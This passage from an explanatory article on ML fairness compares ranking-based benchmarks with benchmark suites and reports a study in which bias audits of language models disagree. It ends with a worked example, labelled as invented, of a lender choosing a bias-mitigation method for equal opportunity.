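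Finally, a ranking always puts some method first, even when every method is inadequate. If a lender can accept a gap of at most 5 points and the three best methods leave gaps of 12, 15 and 18, the lender can't use any of them. ABCFair's tables avoid this problem by leaving a cell empty when no run meets the limit.

### Benchmark suites without leaderboards

In *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024) argue that researchers should keep benchmarks but stop using them to rank models by a single fairness score. They propose reporting separate results from a benchmark suite, a collection of tests that covers many possible harms.

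One example is software that writes image captions. Some blind users want captions to mention a person's apparent gender because it helps them understand the scene. Some transgender and non-binary people object to software guessing anyone's gender. One test might reward correct guesses and another might reward not guessing. Averaging the two scores would hide the disagreement, and a model could raise its average by getting better for one group and worse for another.

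A second objection is that researchers competing to top a leaderboard may find ways to improve their scores that don't help anyone, such as making a model equally bad for every group. Wang and colleagues would instead judge research progress by whether a new method lets people control a trade-off they couldn't control before.

### Ten audits that disagree about ten models

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (September 2026), Guey, Bougault and colleagues provide evidence against relying on a single score. They ran ten audits for occupational gender bias on the same ten large language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight audits clearly detected the bias. On the other two, the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

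The eight audits did not agree on which models were more biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every audit ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. W was 0.07, compared with an average of 0.12 for random rankings.

The audits even disagreed on the direction of the bias:

| Audit | What the model has to do | Average result |
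|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person | 0.57 towards male stereotypes |
| WinoBias | Decide whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 towards male stereotypes |
| Hiring | Choose between two equal candidates | 0.37 in favour of women |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | 0.38 in favour of women |

Models tended to follow stereotypes when they wrote freely but to favour women when they had to choose. The pattern was similar for social class. In the hiring audit, the models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions.

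Guey and colleagues tested whether the audits disagreed because the ten models were too similar to rank. When they added six older or smaller models, some individual audits became more reliable. Marked Personas, for example, rose from 0.39 to 0.71 in reliability, where 1 means that a new set of questions would give the same ranking. But agreement between audits stayed at chance level, with a W of 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six added models alone. They conclude that the audits probably measure different things.

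The study is too small to rule out weak agreement among the audits. Each audit had only 12 to 40 questions, and Guey and colleagues estimate that Marked Personas would need about 248, up from 40, to rank such similar models reliably. They also rebuilt the audits themselves, so the original versions might behave differently. Age was a partial exception. The audits agreed on it more than chance would predict (W = 0.32), but this agreement was no longer significant when they left out audits with almost no variation between models.

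The main gender ranking also covered only nine models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose a candidate in any hiring question, so it had no score and was left out. Refusing to choose between candidates based on their names may well be the right response, but it earns no credit in the ranking. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate result.

These audits compare models, not bias-mitigation methods, but a method may likewise improve results on one audit and not on another. A company checking a method should therefore choose an audit that resembles how it will use the model.

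### Why practitioners still need a shortlist

A suite gives the user many numbers to interpret. ABCFair can already calculate 42 fairness violations for each trained model, and the user has to decide which ones matter.

*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) studied 204 software projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries, along with 4,212 posts in the libraries' public issue discussions. Developers often asked which method to follow, and generally lacked the expertise to use the libraries effectively or check the results.

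Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They allow for specialised leaderboards, in which experts rank models for one well-understood application and state which values they put first. Such a leaderboard can help narrow down many candidates, though they warn that people tend to trust a ranking and overlook its caveats. A shortlist for one clearly stated problem setting fits their description of a specialised leaderboard.

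### What the documentation leaves out

To make a shortlist, a practitioner needs to know what each method can do, and this is often hard to find out. *BiMi Sheets* examines the online documentation for 20 methods in five toolkits. An expert could at least work out from the documentation where each method intervenes. But for 13 of the 20, it wasn't clear whether the method could handle more than two groups. The documentation for five had no information about whether the method guarantees fairness, and for three it lacked the fairness definition.

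Readers had to deduce some information from other details. This was true of six of the eight characteristics checked for fairret, which three of the researchers who did the check had developed.

One proposal is a standard information sheet for each bias-mitigation method. The sheet has six sections: a description of the method, its place in the pipeline, the type of fairness it addresses, its technical constraints, the datasets used to test it, and basic facts such as version and licence. Each section except the last combines searchable labels with free text. The first 24 sheets have been published.

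The sheets would make it much easier to exclude unsuitable methods, but they have no label for whether a method needs S for new applicants. A lender that can't use S in decisions would have to look for this in the free text. The sheets also describe what a method can do, but not how well it will work on the lender's data.

### A full selection for an invented lender

Suppose a lender has 45,000 past loans. Women received 30% of them, and about 70% of borrowers of each sex repaid. The lender starts by writing down its problem setting:

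| Choice | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Intervention stage | Any, because it trains its own model |
| Access to S | It knows the sex of past borrowers but may not use sex in decisions |
| Groups | Women and men for the correction, with a separate check by sex and age |
| Fairness definition | Equal opportunity |
| Output | A yes/no decision that stays the same if someone reapplies with identical details |
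| Labels | Repayment, which it knows only for loans it made |

These answers rule out several methods before any testing:

| Excluded method | Reason |
|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | Need each applicant's sex |
| Reject option classification | Needs each applicant's sex |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Needs each applicant's sex to edit their features |
| Exponentiated gradient | May give the same application different answers |

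Next, the lender sets a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference in true positive rates. At that limit, if 1,000 women who would repay apply, the model rejects 50 more of them than it would at the men's rate. The lender has to decide whether this is acceptable and explain its decision, since a benchmark can't settle that question. A model could meet the limit once by luck, so the lender requires it to do so in at least nine of ten reruns.

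Published rankings can help a practitioner choose which methods to test. The lender includes reweighing because it rarely did badly in Chen and colleagues' study, and a training penalty because the fairret methods did well on equal opportunity in ABCFair. The lender also includes adversarial debiasing and a group-blind post-processing method, neither of which needs an applicant's sex, and uses an unconstrained model as the baseline.

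The lender sets aside its 5,000 newest loans. In each of ten reruns, it divides the other 40,000 into 24,000 for training, 8,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing. All candidates use the same split and get the same number of hyperparameter trials. For each one, the lender picks the most accurate version with a gap below 4 points on the validation data, which leaves a margin of one point. If no version qualifies, it takes the one with the smallest gap. For the baseline, it simply picks the most accurate model. These are the invented test results:

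| Candidate | Average accuracy | Average gap | Reruns within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 80.5% | 9.1 points | 0 of 10 |
| Reweighing | 80.2% | 6.2 points | 2 of 10 |
| Group-blind post-processing | 79.8% | 4.3 points | 7 of 10 |
| Training penalty | 79.7% | 3.1 points | 9 of 10 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 79.0% | 4.0 points | 6 of 10 |

A ranking by accuracy would put the unconstrained model first. Among methods whose average gap is below 5 points, group-blind post-processing would come first, but it exceeded that limit in three of ten reruns, and its lead of 0.1 points in accuracy is too small to matter. Only the training penalty meets the lender's requirement, and it makes about eight more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants than the unconstrained model.

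The ten test sets overlap, so they aren't ten independent samples. The lender therefore tests the chosen model once on the 5,000 newest loans. Accuracy is 79.3% and the gap is 3.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.4. The result is consistent with the limit but doesn't prove that the model meets it, so the lender has to keep measuring the gap as new loans come due.

The lender also checks smaller groups. Only 105 of the women who repaid were under 25, and the model approves 78% of them, with an interval of about 70% to 86%, so their approval rate could be well below that of other women or slightly above it. The lender reports this uncertainty and plans to repeat the check when it has more data.

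The published report should contain the problem setting, both tables of methods, the number of trials and the results on the newest loans. The reasons for excluding methods are particularly useful to other lenders. A lender that is allowed to use sex in its decisions would know to add group-specific thresholds to the comparison, and one that can accept a gap of 7 points might prefer reweighing. The report should also state that the results cover only applicants the lender approved.
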